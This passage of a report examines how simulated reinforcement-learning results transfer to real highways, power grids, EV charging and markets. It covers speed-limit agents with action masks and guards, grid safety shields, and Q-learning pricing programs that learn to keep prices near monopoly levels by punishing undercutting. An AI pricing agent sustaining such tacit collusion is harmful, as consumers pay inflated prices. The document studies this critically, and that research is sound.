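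Multiplying the output can also badly understate the effect of an error in the input. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and one server, the average time in the system is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the server is busy. If u is 80% and arrivals turn out to be 20% higher than expected, u rises to 96% and the average time becomes five times as long. Running the simulation with 20% more arrivals would have shown this increase, while doubling the simulated average would have given a figure that was still far too low.

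### Deploy, gather more evidence, or stop

An institution can use a corrected estimate to decide whether to deploy a system. Before the trials, it sets the lowest acceptable success rate. Afterwards, it compares that rate with the 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. It deploys the system if the whole interval is above that rate, stops if the whole interval is below it, and gathers more evidence otherwise.

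Suppose both hospitals require a success rate of at least 82%. Without correction, both would deploy immediately, because simulated success was 90%. After correction, the interval for the less accurate simulator runs from 63.5% to 80.5%, which is entirely below 82%, so that hospital should stop. The interval for the more accurate simulator runs from 80.7% to 89.3%, which includes 82%, so the other hospital needs more evidence. If 300 more paired trials followed the same pattern, its interval would narrow to between 82.8% and 87.2%, and it could deploy.

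The hospital should decide in advance when it will check the results. If it recalculates the interval after every trial and deploys the first time the whole interval is above 82%, it will approve bad systems more often than the 95% confidence level implies. It also needs a separate rule for severe harm, because a system that succeeds 85% of the time may still be unacceptable if one of its failures can kill a patient.

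More evidence is not always worth its cost. *Characterization and Valuation of the Uncertainty of Calibrated Parameters* describes value-of-information analysis, which estimates how much an institution would gain by knowing more before it decides. Suppose a hospital is considering a system that has an 80% chance of working, which would save £100,000, and a 20% chance of failing, which would cost £300,000. Deploying it now would gain the hospital £20,000 on average. If the hospital could first find out for certain whether the system works, it would deploy it only if it did, and the average gain would rise to £80,000. A trial is therefore worth at most £60,000, and less if its result would leave some doubt.

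## Speed-limit agents on a Tennessee highway

On 8 March 2024, trained software agents began setting the speed limits on 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The road carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first public use of such a system. The agents made about 34 million decisions in the first six months, and the system was still running in March 2025. The engineers restricted what the agents could do, checked their decisions on live data and then measured some of the results on the road, rather than relying on the simulator's scores.

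### What the agents see and choose

The signs are meant to slow drivers before they reach the back of a queue. A driver approaching a jam might see limits of 60, 50, 40 and 30 mph on four signs in a row, about half a mile apart.

Each sign has its own agent, and all the agents use the same policy. Every 30 seconds, each agent receives the average traffic speed and the occupancy, which is the share of time that vehicles are over the sensor, for its own sign and the next sign upstream. It also receives the limit that the next sign downstream is about to show. The agent then chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The agents decide in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so a low limit at a jam can influence the signs upstream within a single round.

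The reward in training is a weighted sum of three terms:

r = wₐ · adaptability + wₛ · safety + wₘ · mobility.

The reward's adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term favours a gradual reduction ahead of a queue, and the mobility term favours high limits when traffic allows them. All three terms measure how well the limits suit the traffic, so a high reward is not by itself evidence of fewer crashes or shorter journeys.

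### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch of the road with one busy on-ramp. Heavy traffic created a queue in the first hour, and halving the traffic let it clear in the second. The researchers had 5% of the simulated drivers obey the signs because they expected low compliance. The effective rate may be higher, since a driver who obeys also slows the cars behind.

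The researchers then tested the policy, without retraining it, on a 17-mile model of the westbound road with 34 agents, several bottlenecks and different rates of compliance. Traffic flowed better and speeds varied less than under an algorithm of the kind first used on the real signs. The policy could handle more signs because each agent sees only its own surroundings, however long the road is.

The real signs also had to follow rules that training did not guarantee. The engineers enforced one rule with an action mask, which removes forbidden choices before the agent chooses, and the others with safety guards, which correct the choice afterwards.

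| Rule | Example of a violation | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Limits may fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next | 70, 50, 30 | The mask removes the forbidden choices |
| Limits must stay close to the actual speed of traffic | 30 when traffic is moving at 47 | A guard rounds the traffic speed up to the next 10, if the first rule allows it |
| No limit may exceed the local maximum | 70 on a stretch with a maximum of 55 | A guard lowers the limit to the maximum |
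| No single sign may show more than both its neighbours | 30, 60, 50 | A guard lowers the middle limit to match a neighbour |

Before the launch, the engineers tested the agents through shadow running. They fed the agents live readings from the road's sensors and recorded their decisions without carrying them out, while an older, rule-based algorithm controlled the signs. When the engineers saw unwanted behaviour, they adjusted the mask and guards and tried again. Each new version now goes through about a month of shadow running, then a checklist of tests with the traffic centre's software. By December 2024 the team had completed 16 releases.

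Shadow running can reveal software faults, poor handling of missing readings and strange choices in real traffic, without putting drivers at risk. It can't show how drivers would respond to the new limits, because they still see the old ones.

### The mismatch and the guards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, measured how much the simulated observations differed from real ones. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and ten real rush hours, and compared every pair of samples using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of values must move to match the other. For example, simulated speeds of 20, 40 and 60 mph would be 10 mph away from real speeds of 30, 50 and 70 mph.

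The simulated runs closely resembled each other, while the real days varied noticeably. The Wasserstein distance between simulated and real samples was larger than the distances within either group. One known difference was that the real sensors sent data every 30 seconds, compared with every minute in training. But the distance doesn't show whether a mismatch matters. For example, if real traffic is 5 mph faster than simulated traffic, the difference is harmless as long as the best speed limit is the same.

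The guards seldom had to intervene, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that the policy was robust to the mismatch. The table gives the percentage of decisions that the guards left unchanged in the first six months.

| | All signs | Signs without a special limit |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3 | 98.4 |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4 | 93.0 |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4 | 97.6 |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4 | 86.5 |

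The team's figure of "up to 98%" therefore leaves out the signs with a lower local maximum. The agents had trained as if every sign could show 70 mph, so a guard had to correct those signs whenever the road was clear. Across all 67 signs, the guards changed roughly one decision in six. At the eastbound peak, the guards corrected ordinary signs mostly because the chosen limits were too far from the actual traffic speed.

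Even the peak figures are weak evidence that the policy chose well. They count a decision as unchanged even if the mask had already removed some of the agent's options. The guards also check only whether a limit follows the rules, so a sign fixed at 70 mph would pass every check on an empty road at night.

### Better warnings and faster responses

Two of the published results compare the agents with the previous algorithm, so they are the best evidence about the agents themselves.

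Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of warnings with 276 cameras that track vehicles along about four miles of the road. They used the camera data to calculate the speed at every point and simulate journeys through that traffic. A driver needed a warning if the traffic fell below 30 mph between two signs, and received one if the sign before the slowdown showed 30 at the time. Over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the agents gave 88.6% of the necessary warnings, and the older algorithm would have given 74.4%. The reported improvement of 14% is the difference in percentage points. The agents missed 11.4% of the necessary warnings, less than half the 25.6% that the older algorithm would have missed. False warnings were about equally rare with both.

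This time the older algorithm ran in shadow mode, so it and the agents were tested on the same traffic. That makes the comparison fairly strong, although it covers only seven westbound signs and drivers were responding to the agents' speed limits.

The choice of sensor greatly affected the score. When the researchers scored the agents using the same roadside radar that supplied the agents' inputs, the agents appeared to give 98.0% of the necessary warnings. The radar readings were averages over 90 seconds and all lanes, which hid some short slowdowns that the cameras detected. An institution that evaluates a system using only the system's own inputs may miss the same problems the system misses.

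The researchers identified 546 unexpected slowdowns between January and June 2024, caused by crashes and other incidents. The older algorithm took 2.15 minutes on average to lower a limit, and the agents took less than one. The reported reduction of 75% implies about half a minute. A car at 70 mph travels nearly two miles in the time saved. The traffic centre usually logged an incident more than nine minutes after it began, and some staff now check the cameras when the signs change unexpectedly. Because the agents ran in shadow mode until 8 March, part of this comparison uses the times at which they would have lowered limits.

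### What happened to crashes

The claims about crashes concern the whole speed-limit system, which went live on 20 June 2023 with the older algorithm. Zhang and colleagues compared crashes per month in the year before that date with the year after. The agents controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the second year.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
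| Crashes with lowered limits | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Crashes with limits at their maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| All crashes | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

For the year before, the researchers ran old sensor data through the algorithm to work out when it would have lowered the limits.

The reported 26% fall in the crash rate appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise, presumably on the assumption that crashes with the signs at their maximum show what would have happened without the system. Dividing one change by the other gives a reduction of about 24%, and chance variation in such counts makes anything from about 2% to 40% plausible. The assumption is also questionable because, if the signs kept traffic moving, fewer hours would count as congested, and some crashes would move from the first row to the second even if the road was no safer.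 The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%.

Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell from about 86 a year to 43. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. But the road project also included lane-closure signs and new signal timings on nearby roads, which may have contributed if they came into use during the same period. Zhang and colleagues call the crash results preliminary and expect the figures to change.

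### The untested gain in traffic flow

In simulation, the agents' main advantage over the existing algorithm was better traffic flow. Neither paper about the deployment reports travel times or vehicle throughput on the real road, so nobody can calculate a transfer gap for that result. The guards may also reduce the gain in practice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping limits close to the actual traffic speed rules out more unusual ways of breaking up congestion waves. The Tennessee authorities could test for a gain by alternating the two algorithms weekly and comparing travel times.

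### A hundred cars on the same road

Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) describes an earlier experiment on Interstate 24 that aimed to improve traffic flow by controlling some of the cars. From 14 to 18 November 2022, 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues drove on the road. In dense traffic, small changes in speed grow into stop-and-go waves, which waste fuel. A controlled car can leave a larger gap ahead and drive more steadily, so that the cars behind it brake less.

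The idea had worked on a closed circular track, where one controlled car among about 20 reduced fuel use by 20% to 40%. For the highway, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) trained its controllers in a one-lane simulator. The lead car repeated a journey recorded on Interstate 24. One controlled car followed it, along with 24 cars whose simulated human drivers used a standard formula. This was single-agent training, even though 100 controlled cars would share the road.

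Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same type of simulator and reported fuel savings of over 15%. They tested a controller on six recorded journeys that were not in its training data. It drove 4% of the 200 simulated cars. The table gives the increase in miles per gallon across all the cars.

| Journey | Without lane changes | With lane changes |
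|---|---|---|
| 1 (free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many stop-and-go waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% |

With lane changes, only one journey in six shows a gain above 15%. That journey's gain of 15.4% in miles per gallon means 13.3% less fuel for the same distance. Allowing lane changes halved the gain on the fifth journey, probably because other drivers moved into the gaps that the controlled cars left. In a simulated bottleneck, Jang and colleagues found gains of about 1% to 8% for their learned controllers. They report about 3% for the deployed controller.

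The evidence from the road is harder to assess. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. The simulated figure is similar, but it averages over every car in a line with a fixed share of controlled cars, not just the traffic near them. The field estimate also depends on how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the controlled cars, which nobody could observe directly.

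The simulated and real controllers may have differed too. Lichtlé and colleagues tested a controller that set the car's acceleration, while Jang and colleagues also developed controllers that adjust the target speed of a car's cruise control. In an earlier trial with four cars, replaying the recorded drives in the simulator showed only a small gap between simulated and real behaviour. This supports the model of the controlled car, but not the predicted savings for the vehicles behind it.

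### A game that did not transfer

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly complete failure with a single agent playing Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The researchers trained the agent in the usual simulator, which supplies exact images of the game and waits for each move. They then had it play on a separate computer, where it watched the screen through a camera and sent key presses through an electronic keyboard while the game ran without pausing.

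They measured performance as

(agent's score − random player's score) / (average human's score − random player's score),

so 0 is no better than random play and 1 is human level. Averaged over the middle half of 100 games, the agent scored 11.6 in simulation and 0.02 on the real equipment.

In an intermediate test to locate the cause, the researchers kept the camera but let the game wait for the agent's moves, as in the simulator. The agent scored 0.006, so the camera images were enough to cause the failure even without any delay in the controls. The images were slightly blurred, distorted and darker, which would hardly bother a person. Good play was possible with this equipment, since an agent that trained on it for 19 days reached 0.49. But when the researchers moved the cropped camera image by five pixels, that agent's score fell to 0.02.

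### Why the results differed

The type of input is probably the most important difference between the game and the road signs. The Breakout agent learned from thousands of exact pixel values, and the camera changed many of them at once. Training with varied blur, brightness and camera positions (domain randomisation) might have helped. The highway agents receive five numbers that mean the same thing in the simulator and on the road, and averaging removes much of the noise.

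The highway agents also have more time to act. A delay of a tenth of a second can lose the ball in Breakout but hardly matters for a speed limit that changes every 30 seconds. Unlike the Breakout agent, the highway agents have a mask and guards that correct any choice that breaks a rule, and the engineers had refined both during shadow running.

The highway agents also had an advantage that many multi-agent systems lack, because each agent's neighbours on the real road were copies of the same policy, acting in the same order as in training. The simulator therefore could not misrepresent how the other agents would choose in a given situation, as it could with nurses or rival banks. Drivers' behaviour was uncertain, but the measured successes barely depended on it, because a sign can give a correct warning even if every driver ignores it. Fuel savings and better traffic flow do depend on how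 drivers react, and the road evidence for both is much weaker.

No one has tested these explanations separately on the highway. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the speed-limit policy on recorded camera data instead of its usual radar averages, its warning accuracy rose from 88.6% to 94.0%. This shows that the policy worked with a different sensor and that the coarse radar data had caused nearly half of its missed warnings.

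## Power grids and electricity markets

Simulated results should transfer more easily to a power grid than to a highway. Electricity takes a new route as soon as a controller opens a switch, while drivers can ignore a speed limit, and engineers know the equations for those electrical flows well. Even so, the learning agents that researchers test in public simulators are a long way from controlling a real grid. Transmission operators (the organisations that run high-voltage grids) have so far concentrated on tools that advise their staff.

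### What a grid simulator computes

Grid2Op is an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) runs it in five-minute steps. At each step, the simulator updates demand and generation, takes lines out of service for maintenance or after a failure, and applies the agent's action if the rules allow it. It then solves the power-flow equations to find how much electricity each line carries. If a line stays above its limit for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects it. The run ends when supply no longer meets demand or part of the grid is cut off.

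Suppose a power station supplies a town with 300 MW over two lines, each of which can safely carry 250 MW. If a storm brings down one line, the other has to carry all 300 MW. It overheats, the simulator disconnects it, and the town loses power. A chain of failures like this is called a cascade. To prevent cascades, operators require the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, a rule known as N-1 security. Here, that would limit the power station to 250 MW.

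A learning agent can relieve an overloaded line by changing the grid's topology, meaning how its parts connect. Each substation in Grid2Op has two busbars, the conductors that join lines, generators and customers. Moving some connections from one busbar to the other sends electricity along different routes. This costs almost nothing, but there are many possible arrangements. One substation with seven connections has 55, and some in the larger test grids have more than 65,000. The agent can also change how much each generator produces, which operators call redispatch, or cut the output of wind and solar farms. Both cost money because the operator has to compensate the affected companies.

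### How well agents keep a simulated grid running

Marchesini's team built the RL2Grid benchmark with staff from the grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany. Its main score is the survival rate, the share of a simulated month for which the grid keeps running. The researchers tested standard learning algorithms with 50 preselected switching actions, first alone and then with one of two rules based on operators' habits. Under the idle rule, the agent does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. Under the recovery rule, the grid also returns to its original layout when conditions are calm. The table gives the best average survival rate of any algorithm.

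| Simulated grid | Switching, agent alone | Switching, idle rule | Switching, recovery rule | Redispatch, agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 36 substations, unexpected line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, unexpected line failures and batteries | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

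A rate of 0.29 means the grid collapsed after about eight days on average. Specialised agents might do better, since the researchers limited each training run to 48 hours. They could not test the entries from earlier Grid2Op competitions directly, because those agents used different inputs and actions.

Even 0.99 would be a poor score for a real grid. An agent could score 0.99 if it kept the grid running for the whole month in 98% of runs and the grid collapsed halfway through the month in the other 2%. That failure rate would mean a blackout about once every four years.

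When Marchesini and colleagues added penalties for overloads during training on the smallest grid, the agent kept the grid running for less time and overloaded lines more severely. They suspect the extra constraints made the task too hard to learn.

The researchers list several simplifications in the benchmark. Real grids have hundreds or thousands of substations and connection points, and the benchmark's demand data are realistic but synthetic. Real operators cannot connect every component to every busbar, and they do everything they can to prevent overheating instead of waiting for a line to disconnect. The simulator disconnects lines at random, while operators check every single-line failure. If the failure of only one of 59 lines would cause a collapse, a run with ten random line failures has about an 84% chance of never testing that failure.

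### A program that blocks dangerous actions

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) adds a safety shield, a program that checks each action before the grid carries it out. The shield simulates the action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. The agent then does nothing for that step. The agents could choose only between doing nothing and disconnecting one line.

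Malik disconnected a line on the 14-substation grid and measured how long each system survived, up to 200 steps. The hierarchical agent in the table uses a learned policy to propose a general action and a second layer to check and execute it.

| | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
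| Hierarchical agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped the ordinary agent survive longer, but lines still exceeded their limits. One likely reason is that doing nothing is not a safe alternative when a failure has already overloaded a line.

Malik then moved agents trained on the small grid to a larger one without retraining. All four versions, including the ordinary agent without a shield, survived the full 200 steps, so this test gives no evidence that the shield was necessary. The ordinary agent's peak loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the full system. The test was also short. Its 200 five-minute steps covered less than 17 hours, while the RL2Grid agents that scored only 0.06 lasted about 480 steps on average.

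The test also favours the shield because the shield predicts each action's effect with the same simulator that determines the result. A real shield would need a separate model of the grid, which Malik acknowledges would have to be fast and either reliable or deliberately cautious. If real flows were 5% higher than the model predicted, an action approved at 97% of a line's limit would load the line to about 102%. The preprint also gives two different sizes for the large grid and still contains a drafting note about replacing charts, so its results need independent confirmation.

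### Advice to operators and automatic control

In automatic control, the software's decision takes effect without a person's approval. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes *Grid Mind*, a framework that aims to control a grid's voltage this way, but leaves tests on larger grid models to future work. An advisory tool only proposes actions, and an operator decides whether to use them.

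The European AI4REALNET project is developing learning agents for both roles. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and its partners include RTE and the Dutch operator TenneT. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, work up to September 2025 included simulated environments and an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation of the project's software, describes a plan to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that one of the project's two grid use cases covers moving the assistant from simulation to real operation. In this use case, the assistant's tasks include warning the operator when limited data prevent it from acting alone.

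TenneT has put a simpler tool into use. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes software that recommends topology changes for the next day. It covers nine substations in a congested part of the Dutch grid and searches through possible layouts instead of using a trained agent. The first deployment gives operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which TenneT might update once a month. Calculating new plans every day would take too long, and operators would have to understand each unfamiliar plan before they could use it safely. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) also recommends preselected layouts, on the grounds that it is impractical for operators to search for the best layout in real time.

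Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. This figure appears to come from power-flow calculations on forecasts, not from measurements after operators changed the grid. They list comparison with real-time data as future work.

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a faster search used at Elia Group, which owns grid operators in Belgium and Germany. A program makes random changes to grid layouts, keeps the best of each type and repeats. Planners at two European operators are evaluating it. On one historical case from each operator, the best layouts reduced the calculated overload from 1,269 MW to 160 MW and from 2,637 MW to 905 MW. In the second case, a simpler layout left 918 MW, and the researchers expect operators to prefer it because the difference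 hardly exceeds the usual forecast error.

None of these reports contains a result from a live grid that matches the simulated claims. They also use different baselines, which affects how large a gain looks. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* found that the best topology could in theory reduce its measure of congestion management effort by up to 50.7%. German operators already achieve about 70% of that reduction with their existing methods, so the remaining gain over current practice is about 24%.

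Operators can also identify what a simulation leaves out. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed proposed grid layouts to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into constraints for the software (*Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, 2026). *InnOpTEM*, a German research project, concluded that operators still need to check proposals extensively, including for dangerous short-circuit currents and for extra load on lower-voltage grids.

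An advisory tool lets an institution measure the transfer gap before it automates anything. When operators carry out a recommendation, they can compare the predicted flows with the measured ones. They should then rerun the simulation with the actual demand to separate errors in the forecast from errors in the grid model. When they reject a recommendation, they can still check what the simulation predicted would happen if they left the grid unchanged.

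### Known physics and rare cascades

Shadow running should reveal more on a grid than on Interstate 24, where it could not show how drivers would respond. Grid engineers can estimate from live data how a switching action would have changed power flows.

Those estimates still depend on good measurements and an accurate model. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes that missing or erroneous data can be common in real grids, and that small changes to the input can mislead trained models. The full equations also take too long to solve for every possible action, so Elia's program searches with a simplified version and uses the full equations only to check promising layouts.

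In one of the two historical cases, only 16.9% of the layouts proposed by the simplified model passed the full check. About a quarter failed because they increased the overload or the number of overloaded lines, although the simplified model had predicted an improvement. For many others, the full calculation did not reach a solution, which Westerbeck and colleagues suspect often indicates a voltage collapse. The search may make such errors more common by exploiting flaws in the simplified model. The full model is itself a simulation, so these figures do not measure failures on a real grid.

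Rare cascading failures are harder to assess because they may not occur during a trial. Suppose a new controller saves €100,000 a day in congestion costs but raises the chance of a €1 billion blackout from one in 100,000 per day to one in 5,000. The expected cost of blackouts rises from €10,000 to €200,000 a day, so the controller loses €90,000 a day on average. Yet a year-long trial would have about a 93% chance of passing without a blackout, in which case the operator would see only the savings.

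Grid operators need stress tests as well as live trials. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026) proposes three stages: specifying requirements, developing the system offline, and running it online under supervision. The system must meet each stage's criteria before moving to the next. For a controller that changes the grid's layout, the criteria should cover its behaviour after failures as well as its average savings, since some layouts that relieve congestion leave fewer alternative routes for power when a line fails.

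### When many chargers follow one signal

A simulation of one household can be accurate for that household and still miss a failure on its street. Suppose 100 homes share a 400 kW transformer, and 60 of them have an electric car that needs three hours of charging at 7 kW. Everything else in the homes uses 50 kW in total at night, and electricity is cheap from midnight to 6 am.

A charging agent trained on one household learns to start charging at midnight. If only one of the 60 homes on a transformer uses the agent, the transformer supplies 57 kW while the car charges, and the agent saves money without causing problems. If all 60 homes use it, their cars all start charging at midnight, and the much larger load can strain the transformer.

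| How the cars charge | Most cars charging at once | Peak load |
|---|---|---|
| One car starts at midnight | 1 | 57 kW |
| All 60 start at midnight | 60 | 470 kW |
| Each starts at a random time between midnight and 3 am | 60 | 470 kW |
| Half start at midnight and half at 3 am | 30 | 260 kW |

The agent behaves in every home as it did in the simulation. The mistake is to treat the load on the transformer as fixed when the agents together determine it. A field trial in ten homes would miss the problem too, because the peak would be only 120 kW and the transformer overloads only when more than 50 cars charge at once.

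With these numbers, random starting times only shorten the overload. Just before 3 am, nearly every car has started and none has finished, so the load is above 400 kW from about 2:30 to 3:30. Dividing the cars into two groups works better because it keeps the load at 210 kW, the average needed to deliver 1,260 kWh in six hours.

Changing the price may only move the peak. If the electricity company responds by making only the hours from 3 am to 6 am cheap, all 60 agents will move to 3 am and cause the same overload. A useful simulation therefore has to include every home on the transformer, the software that the chargers share, and the company's response to their demand. On a national scale, a million such chargers starting together would add 7 GW of demand.

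### When the market rules change

Forecasting the effect of new market rules requires a separate model of how power companies bid, because even a perfect model of power flows cannot predict what price a company will ask.

Suppose three generators can each supply 100 MW, at costs of £20, £40 and £60 per MWh, and demand is 250 MW. In a uniform-price auction, every generator receives the highest accepted bid. If they bid their costs, the price is £60 per MWh and buyers pay £15,000 an hour. A regulator considers a pay-as-bid auction, in which each generator receives its own bid instead.

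| | Bids (£ per MWh) | Buyers pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | 20, 40, 60 | £15,000 |
| Pay-as-bid, bids unchanged | 20, 40, 60 | £9,000 |
| Pay-as-bid, bids adjusted | 59, 59, 60 | £14,800 |

A simulation that keeps the old bids predicts a saving of 40%. But the two cheaper generators no longer gain from a high market price, so they raise their bids to just below £60, and the saving falls to about 1%. This is Lucas's objection to using models fitted under old rules to predict the effects of new ones. The actual saving would depend on how well the companies can predict demand and one another's bids.

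The result also depends on competition. The first two generators can supply only 200 MW, so buyers need 50 MW from the third whatever it charges. Under either rule, the third generator could ask for far more than £60 unless the regulator capped prices. This would not appear in a simulation whose agents always bid their costs, but it might appear if the agents learned how to bid.

In 2001, England and Wales replaced a central electricity pool with trading arrangements based on direct contracts. Comparing average prices before and after such a reform is not enough to test a simulation. Suppose a model predicts that new rules will raise the price by £1 per MWh, and the price then falls from £25 to £22. The forecast could still be right if cheaper fuel and new power stations reduced the price by £4 over the same period. But the new rules may also have caused part of the fall, in which case the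 forecast was wrong.

A fairer test would keep the simulated companies' learning rules as they were before the reform, but use the fuel costs, power stations and owners that the market had afterwards. The modeller would run the simulation under both the old and the new market rules. If the simulated bids and average price under the new rules matched the real ones, the model's estimate of the reform's effect would deserve more confidence. A regulator can make this test possible by storing the model and its forecasts before the new rules take effect.

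## Banks, payments and markets

Companies increasingly let software set their prices, and competing programs might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Economists have studied this possibility in simulated markets and at real petrol stations. Banks and trading firms also simulate how competitors react to one another. However, the events they most want to predict, such as bank runs and market crashes, are rare, so they have less real behaviour to compare with their results.

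### How simulated sellers learned to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same time in every period. Seller i, charging pᵢ, sells

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

and earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ, because each unit costs 1. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product. The formula gives these profits:

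| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

If the sellers competed only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. Two separate sellers would both be better off at 1.93, but each could then earn more by undercutting the other. The high price can last only if each seller expects to lose more later from undercutting than it gains at first.

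Each seller's program uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each price in each situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so with 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. In each period the program takes four steps:

1. It finds the entries for the last pair of prices.
2. It picks the price with the highest entry or, with a probability that shrinks over time, a random price. In the main experiment this probability is still 67% after 100,000 periods but only 2% after a million.
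3. It observes its profit and its rival's price.
4. It updates the entry for the price it charged:

new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × highest entry in the new situation).

The factor of 0.95 discounts future profit. If the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.34 and the highest entry in the new situation is 5.20, the profit plus the discounted future value is 0.34 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.28. The new entry is then 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.28, or about 5.04. The procedure contains no reference to the rival's interests and no instruction to cooperate.

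Calvano and colleagues ran this market 1,000 times, usually until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the outcome as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 at the one-period equilibrium and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a monopoly. With two sellers Δ averaged 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings for learning and random exploration, and fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

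To test whether the high prices were only a result of poor learning, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and the two usually returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the second program's cut was about 13%, whatever the size of the first cut, and the program that cut first lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit on average. In over 95% of cases, undercutting did not raise a program's profit. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a cut, profits were only slightly above the competitive level.

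### New rivals

The programs learned strategies that were largely specific to the rivals they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with rivals trained in separate runs of the same market, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

This matters because companies are unlikely to train such programs from scratch in a live market. With one typical group of settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if a program sets a price every five minutes. A company would presumably train its program in simulation first, but its real rivals would have trained elsewhere. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the market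 they had trained in to a different one.

The result also affects how a competition authority should test pricing software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a suspect program and run it in a copy of its market. If the authority pairs the program with an unfamiliar opponent and stops the test early, it may see prices close to the competitive level and wrongly clear a program that keeps prices high with its usual rivals. The authority should test the competitors' actual programs together and let them adapt.

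### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. Nobody had published a list of stations that used the software, so the researchers used detailed price records to infer which ones did.

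Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, explain the method in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The researchers looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

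Stations that buy software may differ from those that do not. For example, a station that expects higher margins might be more willing to pay for it. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices often subsidise new technology. This removes the influence of purely local reasons for adopting, but a brand that introduced software might have changed its pricing strategy in other ways at the same time.

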